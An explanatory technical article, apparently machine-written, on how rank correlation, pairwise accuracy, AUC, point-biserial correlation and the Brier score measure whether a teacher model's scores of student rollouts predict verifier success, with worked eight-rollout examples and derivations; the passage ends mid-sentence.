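# Measuring how well a teacher model's scores predict success: rank correlation, pairwise accuracy, AUC, point-biserial correlation and the Brier score

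## What a teacher scorer does and how its scores are tested

A teacher scorer is a language model that gives a number to each attempt another model, the student, makes at a problem. A complete attempt is called a rollout. Developers use the scores mainly in training, to steer the student towards some rollouts and away from others. A verifier, such as a set of unit tests for a program or an answer checker for a mathematics problem, decides whether a rollout succeeded. The teacher's scores are useful only if successful rollouts tend to score differently from failed ones. Six common statistics for checking this are Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ, pairwise accuracy, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the point-biserial correlation and the Brier score. They measure different things, so a teacher that looks good on one can look useless on another.

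### On-policy distillation and self-distillation

Ordinary distillation trains a student model on text from a stronger teacher model, so the training covers situations that arise in the teacher's writing but may be rare in the student's own. Helwig (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation (OPD)*, a documentation page for the training library verl, gives the example of a teacher that favours geometric proofs and a student that favours algebraic ones. The student trains on geometric proofs but still writes algebraic ones, for which it never gets guidance.

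In on-policy distillation the student writes the text. It samples one or more rollouts for a problem. At every position in a rollout the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A simple version looks only at the token the student actually wrote and gives it the reward

$$r_t = \log q(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

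where $x$ is the problem, $y_{<t}$ the rollout so far, $\pi$ the student, $q$ the teacher, and $c$ any extra text in the teacher's prompt. The reward is positive where the token is more likely under the teacher than under the student, and the update then makes that token more likely.

A teacher is useful because it supplies a signal at every token, whereas a verifier returns one result per rollout and doesn't show which step mattered. Methods such as GRPO, which compare each rollout with the average of its group, get no training signal from a problem on which every rollout failed, but a teacher still provides one. The method is also used in industry. Helwig cites the technical reports on DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5 for a variant with several specialised teachers.

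Self-distillation can be used when no stronger teacher is available. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as student and teacher, but gives the teacher privileged context, meaning information that the student does not get. In the paper's sample prompt, the student is asked for the derivative of a quadratic at x = 2. The teacher's prompt contains the same question, a worked solution ending in 14, and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The student's rollout is then inserted where the teacher's answer would have gone, and a single pass of the network gives a probability for every token in the rollout, without the teacher writing anything. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026) describes the same step at the code level. The pass runs over the student's recorded token IDs and generates no new tokens, which avoids any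 decoding and re-encoding that could change what the teacher scores.

The privileged context can be something other than a solution. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, used error messages from failed programs, or a successful rollout of the same problem when the group contained one. In one example, the student writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." When the same model re-evaluates its code with that feedback in the prompt, the probabilities it assigns to the code fall in the part that needs changing and stay roughly level elsewhere. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures*, showed the teacher other rollouts of the same problem, failures as well as successes.

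### From token probabilities to one score

A rollout may have thousands of tokens, and testing the teacher against a verifier requires one number for the whole. Yu and colleagues took the average log-probability that the teacher gives the rollout's tokens:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log q\big(y^{(i)}_t \mid x, c, y^{(i)}_{<t}\big).$$

In a toy rollout of three tokens with teacher probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the natural logarithms are about −0.11, −0.69 and −0.22, and their average is −0.34. We divide by the length $T_i$ because every extra token adds a term that is zero or negative, so a plain sum would mostly penalize long rollouts.

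Other studies subtract the student's probabilities from the teacher's. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) sums the difference in log-probability over a span of tokens, and *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) averages the difference in plain probability. Subtracting can reverse the ranking of two rollouts. Suppose rollout A has an average log-probability of −0.30 under the teacher and −0.25 under the student, while rollout B has −0.40 and −0.50. A scores higher on the teacher's log-probability alone, but B scores higher on the difference (+0.10 against −0.05), because the teacher's context made B more likely and A less likely. A result about one kind of score may therefore not hold for the other.

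Neither kind weights the text evenly. In the rollouts that *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) examined, the gap between teacher and student was 1 or more on only 3.08% of tokens, but those tokens made up 51.78% of the total absolute gap. A rollout's score may therefore depend on a few dozen words.

### Why a teacher with the answer can score badly

A model with the solution in its prompt is not necessarily a good judge of attempts, because a log-probability measures how expected a piece of text is, and a correct solution can be unexpected. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the equation 2z + 3 = 11 and the hint "Subtract 3, then divide by 2; z = 4." The rollout opens with "Let's think step by step", carries out those two operations and reaches 4. Its teacher-minus-student differences still add up to −2.6, because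 the opening phrase and several of the correct steps have negative differences.

There is one case in which a likelihood comparison does rank tokens properly. Let $q_1(v)$ be the probability of token $v$ among continuations that will succeed, and $q_0(v)$ its probability among those that will fail. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\log \frac{q_1(v)}{q_0(v)} = \operatorname{logit} P(\text{success} \mid v) - \operatorname{logit} P(\text{success}),$$

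where logit $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A token with a higher ratio leads to success more often. The catch, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, is that a prompt with a helpful hint and a prompt with a misleading one need not produce anything like $q_1$ and $q_0$. The two hints may also differ in length, formatting or the numbers they mention, and the ratio picks up all of it.

The score partly reflects style. Zhao and colleagues found that a small set of stylistic tokens diverged far more between teacher and student than mathematical tokens did, and these dominated training until they capped each token's contribution. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) studied words such as "wait" and "hmm", which a model uses when it reconsiders what it has written. A larger teacher supported these words when it didn't have the solution, but penalised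 them when the solution was in its prompt. A rollout can therefore lose score for reconsidering its work, even when doing so led it to the right answer.

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) offer a more structural explanation in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*. They argue that finding a mistake takes reasoning, because the rollout has to be compared with the solution, and a scoring pass writes no reasoning. They located the first error in each of several hundred wrong rollouts and measured how strongly the teacher's probabilities shifted there, in standard deviations of the shifts after error-free sentences. For Qwen3-1.7B with the reference solution in its prompt, the shift was −0.17 on logic puzzles, and +0.14 and +0.07 on two levels of mathematics. When they replaced the solution with a critique that the stronger model GPT-5.2 had written from that same solution,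 the shifts rose to +0.75, +0.99 and +0.78.

Some of that rise surely reflects the stronger critic, since the figures were only +0.16, +0.25 and +0.18 when Qwen3-1.7B wrote its own critiques. The explanation fits the results better for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo-3, whose own critiques gave +0.47, +0.54 and +0.40, compared with +0.09, +0.21 and +0.15 with the reference solution.

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested separately whether a model can use a solution and whether it can spot an error. On problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all twelve screening attempts, the model succeeded 1.14% of the time without the solution and 64.20% with it. But when teachers of three model sizes were shown the beginning of a rollout that already contained an error and asked whether it was correct so far, they caught the error in only 13.0% to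 25.5% of cases, even with the solution. This shows that using a solution and spotting an error are separate abilities, though the test bears only indirectly on token scores because it asked for a verdict in words.

A teacher can still score rollouts fairly well. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* tested two separate teachers, without self-distillation, on 120 rollouts from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. With either teacher, a randomly chosen correct rollout scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 70% of the time, though this estimate is imprecise because only 17 of the rollouts were correct.

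Yu and colleagues test the scores on a fixed set of student rollouts. The verifier labels the rollouts, and the teacher scores them under different contexts. Because the rollouts and labels stay the same, any change in how well the scores agree with the labels comes from the context. Asking the teacher for the answer would be the wrong test, since it may copy the answer from its prompt.

### The six metrics

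Suppose a problem has $n$ rollouts. Rollout $i$ has score $s_i$ and outcome $r_i$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The base rate π is the share of rollouts that succeed. The definitions below follow Yu and colleagues, who treat ties differently from some textbooks.

Three of the metrics count pairs made up of one success and one failure. Let $C$ be the number of such pairs in which the success has the higher score, $D$ the number in which the failure does, and $T$ the number of ties. Then

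$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{C}{C+D+T}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \frac{C + T/2}{C+D+T}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the right order, and a tie counts as a miss. AUC, also called AUROC, is the probability that a random success outscores a random failure, with half credit for a tie, so that 0.5 is chance. Kendall's τ takes correct pairs minus incorrect ones and ignores ties altogether. (Statisticians usually call this version Goodman and Kruskal's gamma. Kendall's original formula divides by all pairs, including pairs of two successes or two failures.)

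Spearman's ρ replaces scores and outcomes by their ranks and takes the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists:

$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}\big(\operatorname{rank}(s),\, \operatorname{rank}(r)\big).$$

Equal values share their average rank. With two successes among five rollouts, the three failures all have outcome rank 2 and the successes 4.5.

The point-biserial correlation skips the ranking and correlates the raw scores with the outcomes. It works out as

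$$r_{pb} = \frac{\bar{s}_1 - \bar{s}_0}{\sigma_s}\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)},$$

where $\bar{s}_1$ and $\bar{s}_0$ are the mean scores of successes and failures and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of all the scores. A success that scores far above the rest therefore counts for more than one that barely leads.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

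$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - r_i)^2.$$

An average log-probability has to be converted into a predicted probability of success. Yu and colleagues use the sigmoid function, $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-s_i})$, which turns the toy score of −0.34 into 0.42. This conversion is a convention, and it is slightly awkward because an average log-probability is never above zero, so the predicted probability is never above 0.5.

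| Metric | Depends on | Range | Tied scores of a success and a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | order only | −1 to 1 | share an average rank |
| Kendall's τ | order only | −1 to 1 | have no effect |
| Pairwise accuracy | order only | 0 to 1 | count as a miss |
| AUC | order only | 0 to 1 | count as half |
| Point-biserial correlation | order and distance | −1 to 1 | no special rule |
| Brier score | absolute value | 0 to 1, lower is better | no special rule |

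The groups of metrics differ in which changes to the scores affect them. Any transformation that keeps the order, such as cubing every score, leaves the four order-only metrics unchanged but generally changes the point-biserial correlation. Adding 5 to every score changes only the Brier score.

A teacher's scores can be tested for discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the scores separate successes from failures, whatever their absolute values. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed success rates. For example, about 70% of the rollouts given a 70% chance of success should succeed. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a study of models that forecast world events, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) note that a signal can have either property without the other. If 30% of rollouts succeed, a forecaster that predicts 30% for every rollout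 is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell any two apart. The Brier score is often treated as a measure of calibration, but it also depends on discrimination. Even so, a constant forecast can get a better Brier score than poorly calibrated predictions that rank the rollouts perfectly.

The results also depend on which rollouts are compared. Within-prompt metrics compare rollouts of the same problem and then average over problems. Pooled metrics combine the rollouts of all problems, so a teacher can do well on them just by giving higher scores to easier problems. Within a prompt, every metric except the Brier score needs a mixed group, one with at least one success and one failure. Other groups have no successes to compare with failures, so researchers have to either leave them out or assign a default value.

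### What each use of a score requires

Keeping the best of several sampled answers only requires a scorer to rank the best one first, but training requires more. *More Informed Teachers, Less Reliable Supervision* (2026) shows that a teacher can choose correct answers more often than chance and still produce a training signal that pushes against most of them. The teacher had the evidence and the answer in its prompt and chose between two student rollouts for each of 782 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. Its choice was correct in 60.36% of cases, against 56.14% for random choice, a small but real advantage. However, 78.18% of the 472 correct rollouts it chose received a negative net weight under ordinary on-policy distillation, mostly because of the explanation around the answer.

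The distances between scores also matter in training. Nguyen and colleagues compare a token's score with its action value, which is the expected final result if the student writes that token and then carries on as usual. They prove that, for small changes to the student's next-token probabilities, the benefits calculated from the scores are proportional to the true benefits only if the score equals the action value multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant offset. Suppose three tokens have action values 0, 1 and 2 and scores 0, 1 and 4. The scores rank the tokens correctly, but they make moving probability from the middle token to the best one look three times as valuable as moving the same amount from the worst to the middle, when the two moves are equally valuable. A metric that uses only the order of the scores cannot detect this error. The point-biserial correlation does respond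 to distances, but between whole rollouts, so it is a much coarser check than the proof calls for.

A third use is to treat the score as a probability, for instance to stop sampling once some rollout is 90% likely to be right, or to pass doubtful rollouts to a person. The score then has to match the actual chance of success. A teacher with an AUC of 1 whose scores all lie between 0.01 and 0.02 would never trigger that stopping rule, although a few hundred labelled rollouts would probably be enough to rescale its scores. If a teacher gives nearly every rollout the same score, rescaling can correct the average but little else.

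## Eight rollouts, one ranking, different numbers

Suppose a student makes eight attempts at a problem and two of them succeed, so the base rate π is 0.25. Scorer A gives the successes 0.95 and 0.90, and the failures 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. Both successes outscore every failure, so no scorer could order successes and failures better. The metrics still give quite different numbers:

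| Metric | Scorer A |
|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 1 |
| AUC | 1 |
| Kendall's τ without tied pairs (Goodman and Kruskal's gamma) | 1 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.756 |
| Point-biserial correlation | 0.756 |
| Kendall's τ-b | 0.655 |
| Kendall's τ-a | 0.429 |

The scorer makes no mistakes, but ρ is only 0.756 because the outcome has just two values. Someone who saw only ρ might conclude that the scorer is sometimes wrong.

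### Why a perfect ranking gets 0.756

The eight rollouts form 28 pairs. Twelve of them pair a success with a failure, and the success has the higher score in every one, so pairwise accuracy, AUC and gamma all equal 12/12 = 1. The other 16 pair two failures or two successes, so their outcomes are tied and there is no correct order for a score to match. Kendall's original formula, τ-a, still divides by all 28 pairs and gives 12/28 = 0.429. His later version, τ-b, divides by the geometric mean of the number of pairs with different scores (28) and the number with different outcomes (12), which gives 12/√(28 × 12) = 0.655.

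Spearman's ρ runs into the same problem with ranks. The scores have ranks 1 to 8. The six failures share the outcome rank 3.5 and the two successes share 7.5. After subtracting the mean rank of 4.5, the outcome ranks become −1 for each failure and +3 for each success. The squares add up to 24 for the outcome and 42 for the scores, and the products of the two lists also add up to 24. Therefore

$$\rho = \frac{24}{\sqrt{24 \times 42}} = 0.756.$$

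A correlation of 1 requires the points to lie on a straight line, which is impossible when one list has eight different ranks and the other has only two values.

Cureton (1956), in *Rank-Biserial Correlation*, wanted a coefficient that reaches +1 whenever everything in the higher category outranks everything in the lower one. He subtracted the number of wrongly ordered pairs from the number of correctly ordered ones and divided by the largest possible number of correct pairs. Scorer A gets (12 − 0)/12 = 1. Cureton described his formula as equivalent to both Kendall's τ and Spearman's ρ. This can mislead, because the equivalence holds when the numerator of each is divided by its own maximum, but the usual formula for ρ has a different denominator and still gives Scorer A 0.756.

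Walz, Eberl and Gneiting (2025), in *Assessing Monotone Dependence*, explain why no adjustment can fix a symmetric coefficient, one that stays the same when score and outcome are swapped. Scorer A's scores determine the outcomes, because the rollouts scoring above 0.85 are the successes. The outcomes don't determine the scores, because a failure could have any of six scores. A symmetric coefficient has the same value in both directions, so it can't equal 1 for predicting outcomes from scores and less than 1 for predicting scores from outcomes.

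Their remedy is to drop symmetry and divide by the variation in the outcome alone. For ranks, this gives a coefficient they call asymmetric grade correlation, which here is 24/24 = 1. For pairs, it gives Somers' D, a measure from 1962, which here is 12/12 = 1. Walz and colleagues show that when the outcome is binary, both equal 2·AUC − 1, whatever the base rate. The same quantity is called the "Gini coefficient" in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015), and the R manual page *rank_biserial function* lists Cliff's delta as an alias.

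### From AUC to τ and ρ

The numbers for Scorer A follow from general identities. Let $n_1$ be the number of successes and $n_0$ the number of failures, and suppose that no two scores are equal. Every success–failure pair is then either correct or incorrect, so $C + D = n_1 n_0$, and

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \text{AUC} = \frac{C}{n_1 n_0}, \qquad \text{gamma} = \frac{C-D}{n_1 n_0} = 2\,\text{AUC} - 1.$$

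For τ-b the numerator $C-D$ is the same, and the denominator is the geometric mean of $n_1 n_0$ and all $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. With $n_1 = n\pi$ this becomes

$$\tau_b = (2\,\text{AUC}-1)\sqrt{2\pi(1-\pi)}\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-1}}.$$

Spearman's ρ takes a few more steps. A success's rank is one more than the number of rollouts below it, and those rollouts are either other successes or failures. Added up over all successes, the other successes contribute $n_1(n_1-1)/2$ and the failures contribute $C$. The mean rank of the successes is therefore

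$$\bar R_1 = \frac{n_1+1}{2} + n_0\,\text{AUC},$$

and by the same argument the mean rank of the failures is

$$\bar R_0 = \frac{n_0+1}{2} + n_1(1-\text{AUC}).$$

Subtracting gives $\bar R_1 - \bar R_0 = \frac{n}{2}(2\,\text{AUC}-1)$. Because the outcome ranks have only two values, ρ is simply the point-biserial correlation between the score ranks and the outcomes. The ranks 1 to $n$ have standard deviation $\sqrt{(n^2-1)/12}$, and putting both results into the point-biserial formula gives

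$$\rho = (2\,\text{AUC}-1)\,\sqrt{3\pi(1-\pi)}\,\frac{n}{\sqrt{n^2-1}}.$$

For Scorer A this is 1 × 0.75 × 1.008 = 0.756.

Dey and Zipunnikov (2019) also derive a linear relation between AUC and a Spearman coefficient in *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant R^2 via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula*, but they do not give tied outcomes their average rank. At a base rate of 50%, their coefficient equals 1.5 for a scorer at chance, so it is not comparable with the ρ that software reports.

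### Ceilings and base rates

Setting AUC to 1 gives the highest values that ρ and τ-b can reach:

| Base rate | ρ, eight rollouts | ρ, many rollouts | τ-b, eight rollouts | τ-b, many rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.873 | 0.866 | 0.756 | 0.707 |
| 25% or 75% | 0.756 | 0.750 | 0.655 | 0.612 |
| 12.5% or 87.5% | 0.577 | 0.573 | 0.500 | 0.468 |
| 5% or 95% | – | 0.377 | – | 0.308 |
| 1% or 99% | – | 0.172 | – | 0.141 |

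The maximum τ-a is lower still. Denuit, Mesfioui and Trufin (2016) prove in *Bounds on Concordance-Based Validation Statistics in Regression Models for Binary Responses* that for continuous scores it is 2π(1 − π), where π is the base rate, so it never exceeds 0.5. At a base rate of 5%, the maximum is 0.095, so they advise treating a τ-a above 0.08 as large.

These ceilings make ρ hard to compare across benchmarks. With many rollouts, a teacher with an AUC of 0.75 has a ρ of 0.43 at a success rate of 50% and 0.26 at 10%, and the drop is due entirely to the lower success rate. Conversely, a ρ of 0.30 corresponds to an AUC of 0.67 at a success rate of 50% and 0.79 at 10%.

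On one fixed group of rollouts with untied scores, the choice of metric doesn't matter for comparing teachers, because ρ, τ-b and gamma are all 2·AUC − 1 times a constant. It can matter once researchers average over problems. Take two problems with eight rollouts each, four successes on the first and one on the second. Teacher X has an AUC of 0.5 on the first and 1 on the second. Teacher Y has 0.875 and 0.571. X has the higher average AUC, 0.750 to 0.723, but Y has the higher average ρ, 0.369 to 0.289. This happens because ρ can reach 0.873 on the problem with four successes but only 0.577 on the problem with one, so averaging ρ gives more weight to evenly split problems. There is a case for this weighting, since an even split provides 16 success-failure pairs and a single success only 7, but researchers who average ρ should choose it deliberately.

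The effect appears in real data. *The influence of base rates on correlations* (Babchishin and Helmus, 2015) used records of 60,415 Canadian offenders to relate 109 yes-or-no items, such as features of the criminal history, to an officer's overall risk rating. The share of offenders with an item, its base rate, ranged from 0.2% to 99.7%. The further an item's base rate was from 50%, the smaller its correlation with the rating. The association between that distance and the size of the correlation was −0.81 for the point-biserial correlation and −0.80 for τ-b. AUC was the least affected of the measures compared. The items differed in content as well as frequency, so this is not a controlled test, but the result agrees with the formulas.

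The formula for AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, but a teacher's AUC may still change with it, because harder problems may produce different kinds of failures that are easier or harder to recognise. The precision of an AUC estimate also depends on the base rate. For independent data without ties, a result from Walz and colleagues implies that the standard error of a chance-level AUC is about $1/\sqrt{12\pi(1-\pi)n}$, where $\pi$ is the base rate and $n$ is the number of rollouts. With 400 rollouts, that is 0.029 at a base rate of 50% and 0.066 at 5%. Rollouts of the same problem are not independent, so Sarfati and colleagues resample whole questions when they compute confidence intervals. Even a perfect result on a single group of eight is modest evidence, because a scorer that assigns random numbers would rank both successes on top once in 28 tries on average.

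These identities require a binary outcome. If the verifier gives partial credit, such as the share of unit tests passed, Somers' D and asymmetric grade correlation differ. Walz and colleagues study jointly normal scores and outcomes. With a correlation of 0.6, both measures are about 0.56 when the outcome records only whether a rollout is in the better half. As the outcome becomes finely graded, Somers' D falls to 0.41 and grade correlation rises to 0.58. Grade correlation changes less, so it is the safer choice when the number of tests is arbitrary.

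### What distance does to the point-biserial correlation

Scorer A's point-biserial correlation equals its ρ because its scores are evenly spaced, 0.05 apart, so replacing them with ranks only changes the units. Real scores are rarely evenly spaced. Suppose Scorer B uses average log-probabilities and gives the successes −0.50 and −0.52 and the failures −0.55, −0.56, −0.57, −0.58, −0.59 and −5.0. The last rollout may have broken down into gibberish. Both successes again rank above every failure, so the AUC is 1 and ρ is 0.756.

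The successes average −0.51 and the failures −1.31, a difference of 0.80. But the one extreme failure raises the standard deviation of all eight scores to 1.47, so

$$r_{pb} = \frac{0.80}{1.47}\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.235.$$

If the extreme failure had scored −0.60 instead, scorer B's correlation would have been 0.874. The extremely low score for the worst rollout removes most of that correlation, even though a low score was correct.

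An outlier can also raise a bad scorer's point-biserial correlation. Suppose Scorer C keeps the failure at −5.0, gives the other five failures −0.50 to −0.54, and places the successes below them at −0.55 and −0.56. It gets 10 of the 12 pairs wrong, for an AUC of 0.17, yet its point-biserial correlation is +0.21, nearly the same as Scorer B's. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of how to evaluate scorers of machine translation, gives a similar example with the ordinary Pearson correlation. Adding one outlier to a noisy set of scores raised the Pearson correlation to 0.99, while Kendall's τ was 0.82.

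The base rate also affects the point-biserial correlation. In *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, McGrath and Meyer (2006) report that a gap of 0.80 within-group standard deviations between two groups' means gives a correlation of 0.37 when the groups are equal in size, 0.33 when one group makes up a quarter of the total, and 0.11 when it makes up 2%. They also cite a ceiling of 0.79 on the correlation for normally distributed scores. They don't regard the sensitivity to base rate as a defect in itself, since rare events are harder to predict. But on a hard benchmark, where successes are rare, the correlation may be small even when the scores separate successes from failures fairly well.

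The point-biserial correlation depends on the distances between scores, but it does not detect near-uniform output. Replacing each of Scorer A's scores $s$ with $0.775 + 0.01(s - 0.775)$ moves it 99% of the way to the average, so the scores now run from 0.77325 to 0.77675. This divides both the standard deviation and the difference between the group means by 100, so the correlation is still 0.756. AUC is still 1, and of the six metrics, only the Brier score changes. Checking whether a teacher's scores are practically constant therefore requires looking at their standard deviation or range.

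### Tied scores

Average log-probabilities rarely tie, but rounding can create ties, and a model that grades in words or whole numbers produces many. Deutsch and colleagues found that GPT-4, prompted for quality scores, gave the same score to both translations in 69.6% of pairs of English–German translations, while COMET-22, which outputs decimal numbers, did so in 1.3%.

Rounding the shrunken version of Scorer A to two decimals creates ties. Both successes and the two highest-scoring failures become 0.78, and the other four failures become 0.77. Eight of the 12 success–failure pairs are still in the right order, four are tied, and none is in the wrong order.

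| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Result | Rescaled to run from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded (gamma) | (8 − 0)/(8 + 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Half credit (AUC) | (8 + 2)/12 | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| No credit (pairwise accuracy) | 8/12 | 0.667 | 0.333 |

Spearman's ρ and τ-b fall to 0.577. Cureton's coefficient stays at 1 because its denominator excludes the four of the 12 pairs that no arrangement of the same tied scores could have put in order.

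If $t$ is the share of success–failure pairs with tied scores, the three treatments are related by

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \text{AUC} - \frac{t}{2}, \qquad \text{gamma} = \frac{2\,\text{AUC}-1}{1-t}.$$

A scorer with a pairwise accuracy below 0.5 is therefore not necessarily worse than chance. If half of the pairs are tied, a scorer with an AUC of 0.70 has a pairwise accuracy of 0.45. Gamma can instead make a scorer look too good. A scorer that gives one failure 0.4 and the other seven rollouts 0.5 ties 10 of the 12 pairs, yet its gamma is 1, while its AUC is 0.58. Half credit for ties is the most defensible default, because it equals the expected result of breaking every tie with a coin flip, so a random scorer still averages 0.5.

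Papers and software don't always state how they treat ties. In *The C-index Multiverse*, Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2025) examined R and Python packages for the C-index, an extension of AUC to the time until an event such as a relapse. Packages that nominally computed the same estimator returned different values for the same data, partly because some gave tied predictions half credit and others gave them none. The documentation often lacked the detail needed to tell which rule a package used.

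When every score in a group is the same, AUC is 0.5 and pairwise accuracy is 0, while gamma, τ-b, ρ and the point-biserial correlation are undefined because they divide zero by zero. Researchers commonly drop such groups from the average, and Deutsch and colleagues showed that this rewards a metric for producing ties. They sorted a translation metric's scores into a few wide buckets, so that nearly equal scores became ties. The average τ-b rose by a large margin because many difficult groups became undefined and were dropped.

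Deutsch and colleagues considered assigning zero to undefined groups but objected that this penalises a metric for tying translations that human judges also tied. The objection matters little for a mixed group of rollouts, because the outcomes differ and a constant score doesn't distinguish them. Their own solution, which gives credit for correctly predicted ties, is less suitable for teachers because it would give Scorer A only 12/28, or 0.43, for assigning different scores to rollouts that all failed.

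For convenience, *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* sets AUC to 0.5 for groups that are not mixed. This pulls an average towards chance. If half the problems have mixed groups with a mean AUC of 0.70 and the rest get 0.5, the reported average is 0.60.

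## Why a constant prediction can beat a perfect ranking on the Brier score

Scorer A ranks both successes above all six failures, but its Brier score is poor. The successes have squared errors of only 0.0025 and 0.01, but the failures, which have scores from 0.60 to 0.85, have squared errors between 0.36 and 0.72. The average over the eight rollouts is 0.401. A scorer that outputs 0.25 for every rollout gets 0.1875, less than half as much, although it doesn't rank the rollouts at all.

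| Scorer | Successes | Failures | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer A | 0.90 and 0.95 | 0.60 to 0.85 | 1 | 0.401 |
| Constant | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 |
| Near-uniform, right order | 0.26 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.180 |
| Near-uniform, reversed order | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.195 |

Even the reversed scorer, which gets all 12 success–failure pairs wrong, has a much lower Brier score than Scorer A. The two near-uniform scorers rank the rollouts in opposite ways, but their Brier scores differ by only 0.015. Similarly, one published teacher had the lowest Brier score in its table but ranked rollouts no better than chance.

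### What the Brier score adds up

Write $y_i$ for the outcome of rollout $i$, $p_i$ for the prediction and $\bar p$ for the mean prediction. The Brier score is the mean square of the errors $p_i - y_i$, and the mean square of any list of numbers equals its variance plus the square of its mean. The errors have mean $\bar p - \pi$ and variance $\operatorname{Var}(p) + \operatorname{Var}(y) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(p,y)$. Since outcomes of 0 and 1 have variance $\pi(1-\pi)$,

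$$B = \pi(1-\pi) + (\bar p - \pi)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(p) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(p,y).$$

The psychologist J. Frank Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, called this the covariance decomposition. For Scorer A, whose mean prediction is 0.775, it gives

$$0.1875 + 0.2756 + 0.0131 - 0.0750 = 0.4012.$$

The quantity $\pi(1-\pi)$ is the same for every scorer tested on the same rollouts. The squared bias, $(\bar p - \pi)^2$, depends only on the average prediction, and $\operatorname{Var}(p)$ only on how spread out the predictions are. Neither changes if the scores move to different rollouts. The covariance is the only part that depends on which rollout received which score, and it works out as

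$$\operatorname{Cov}(p,y) = \pi(1-\pi)(\bar p_1 - \bar p_0),$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_0$ are the mean predictions for successes and failures. Yates wrote that the covariance "indexes the heart of forecasting skill".

Scorer A's covariance lowers its Brier score by 0.075, but its bias raises it by 0.276, because its scores average 0.775 when only 25% of rollouts succeed. Subtracting 0.525 from every score removes the bias without changing the ranking, variance or covariance, and lowers the Brier score to 0.126, well below the constant's 0.1875. The near-uniform scorers have almost no bias or variance, so their Brier scores are close to $\pi(1-\pi)$ whichever way they rank the rollouts. The covariance lowers one's Brier score by 0.0075 and raises the other's by the same amount.

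The pattern also appeared in an experiment by Yates, in which 38 students and faculty members gave probabilities for the winners of 20 college basketball games. Home teams won 65% of the games, so predicting 65% for the home team every time would have scored 0.2275. Only nine participants did better. One participant gave the home team 60% in every game, which gives a score of 0.230. The participant just above the median scored 0.243. This person's forecasts averaged 2.6 percentage points higher for games the home team won than for games it lost, but that didn't make up for being 15 percentage points too low on average.

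### Correlation and the best linear recalibration

The covariance is closely related to the point-biserial correlation $r$. With $\sigma_p$ for the standard deviation of the predictions and $\sigma_y = \sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}$ for that of the outcomes, $\operatorname{Cov}(p,y) = r\,\sigma_p\sigma_y$. The Brier score is then

$$B = \sigma_y^2 + (\bar p - \pi)^2 + \sigma_p^2 - 2r\,\sigma_p\sigma_y.$$

A scorer whose average prediction equals the base rate beats the constant prediction only if $\sigma_p$ is between 0 and $2r\sigma_y$. The best spread is half of that limit, $r\sigma_y$. With a correlation of 0.1 and a base rate of 25%, the limit is 0.087 and the best spread is 0.043. A weakly correlated scorer should therefore give predictions that barely vary, and one with no correlation should give the same prediction every time, because any variation would only add to the error.

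Now replace each prediction $p$ with $a + bp$ and choose $a$ and $b$ to minimise the Brier score. The intercept $a$ can always bring the mean prediction to $\pi$, which removes the bias. This leaves

$$\pi(1-\pi) + b^2\operatorname{Var}(p) - 2b\operatorname{Cov}(p,y),$$

which is lowest at $b = \operatorname{Cov}(p,y)/\operatorname{Var}(p)$. Substituting that value gives

$$B_{\text{linear}} = \pi(1-\pi) - \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(p,y)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(p)} = \pi(1-\pi)(1-r^2).$$

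The squared correlation is thus the share of the base-rate score that the best straight-line rescaling can remove. Scorer A has $r^2 = 0.571$, so this rescaling can lower its Brier score from 0.401 to 0.080. This takes a slope of 2.86, which stretches the scores so much that the two lowest become −0.11 and −0.25. These aren't valid probabilities, and setting them to zero lowers the Brier score further, to 0.071. Because Scorer A ranks perfectly, a nonlinear rule can do better still. Mapping scores above 0.85 to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a Brier score of zero on these eight rollouts, though the same cut-off can't be expected to work perfectly on new ones.

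Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, rewrites the same sum as three parts that can't be negative:

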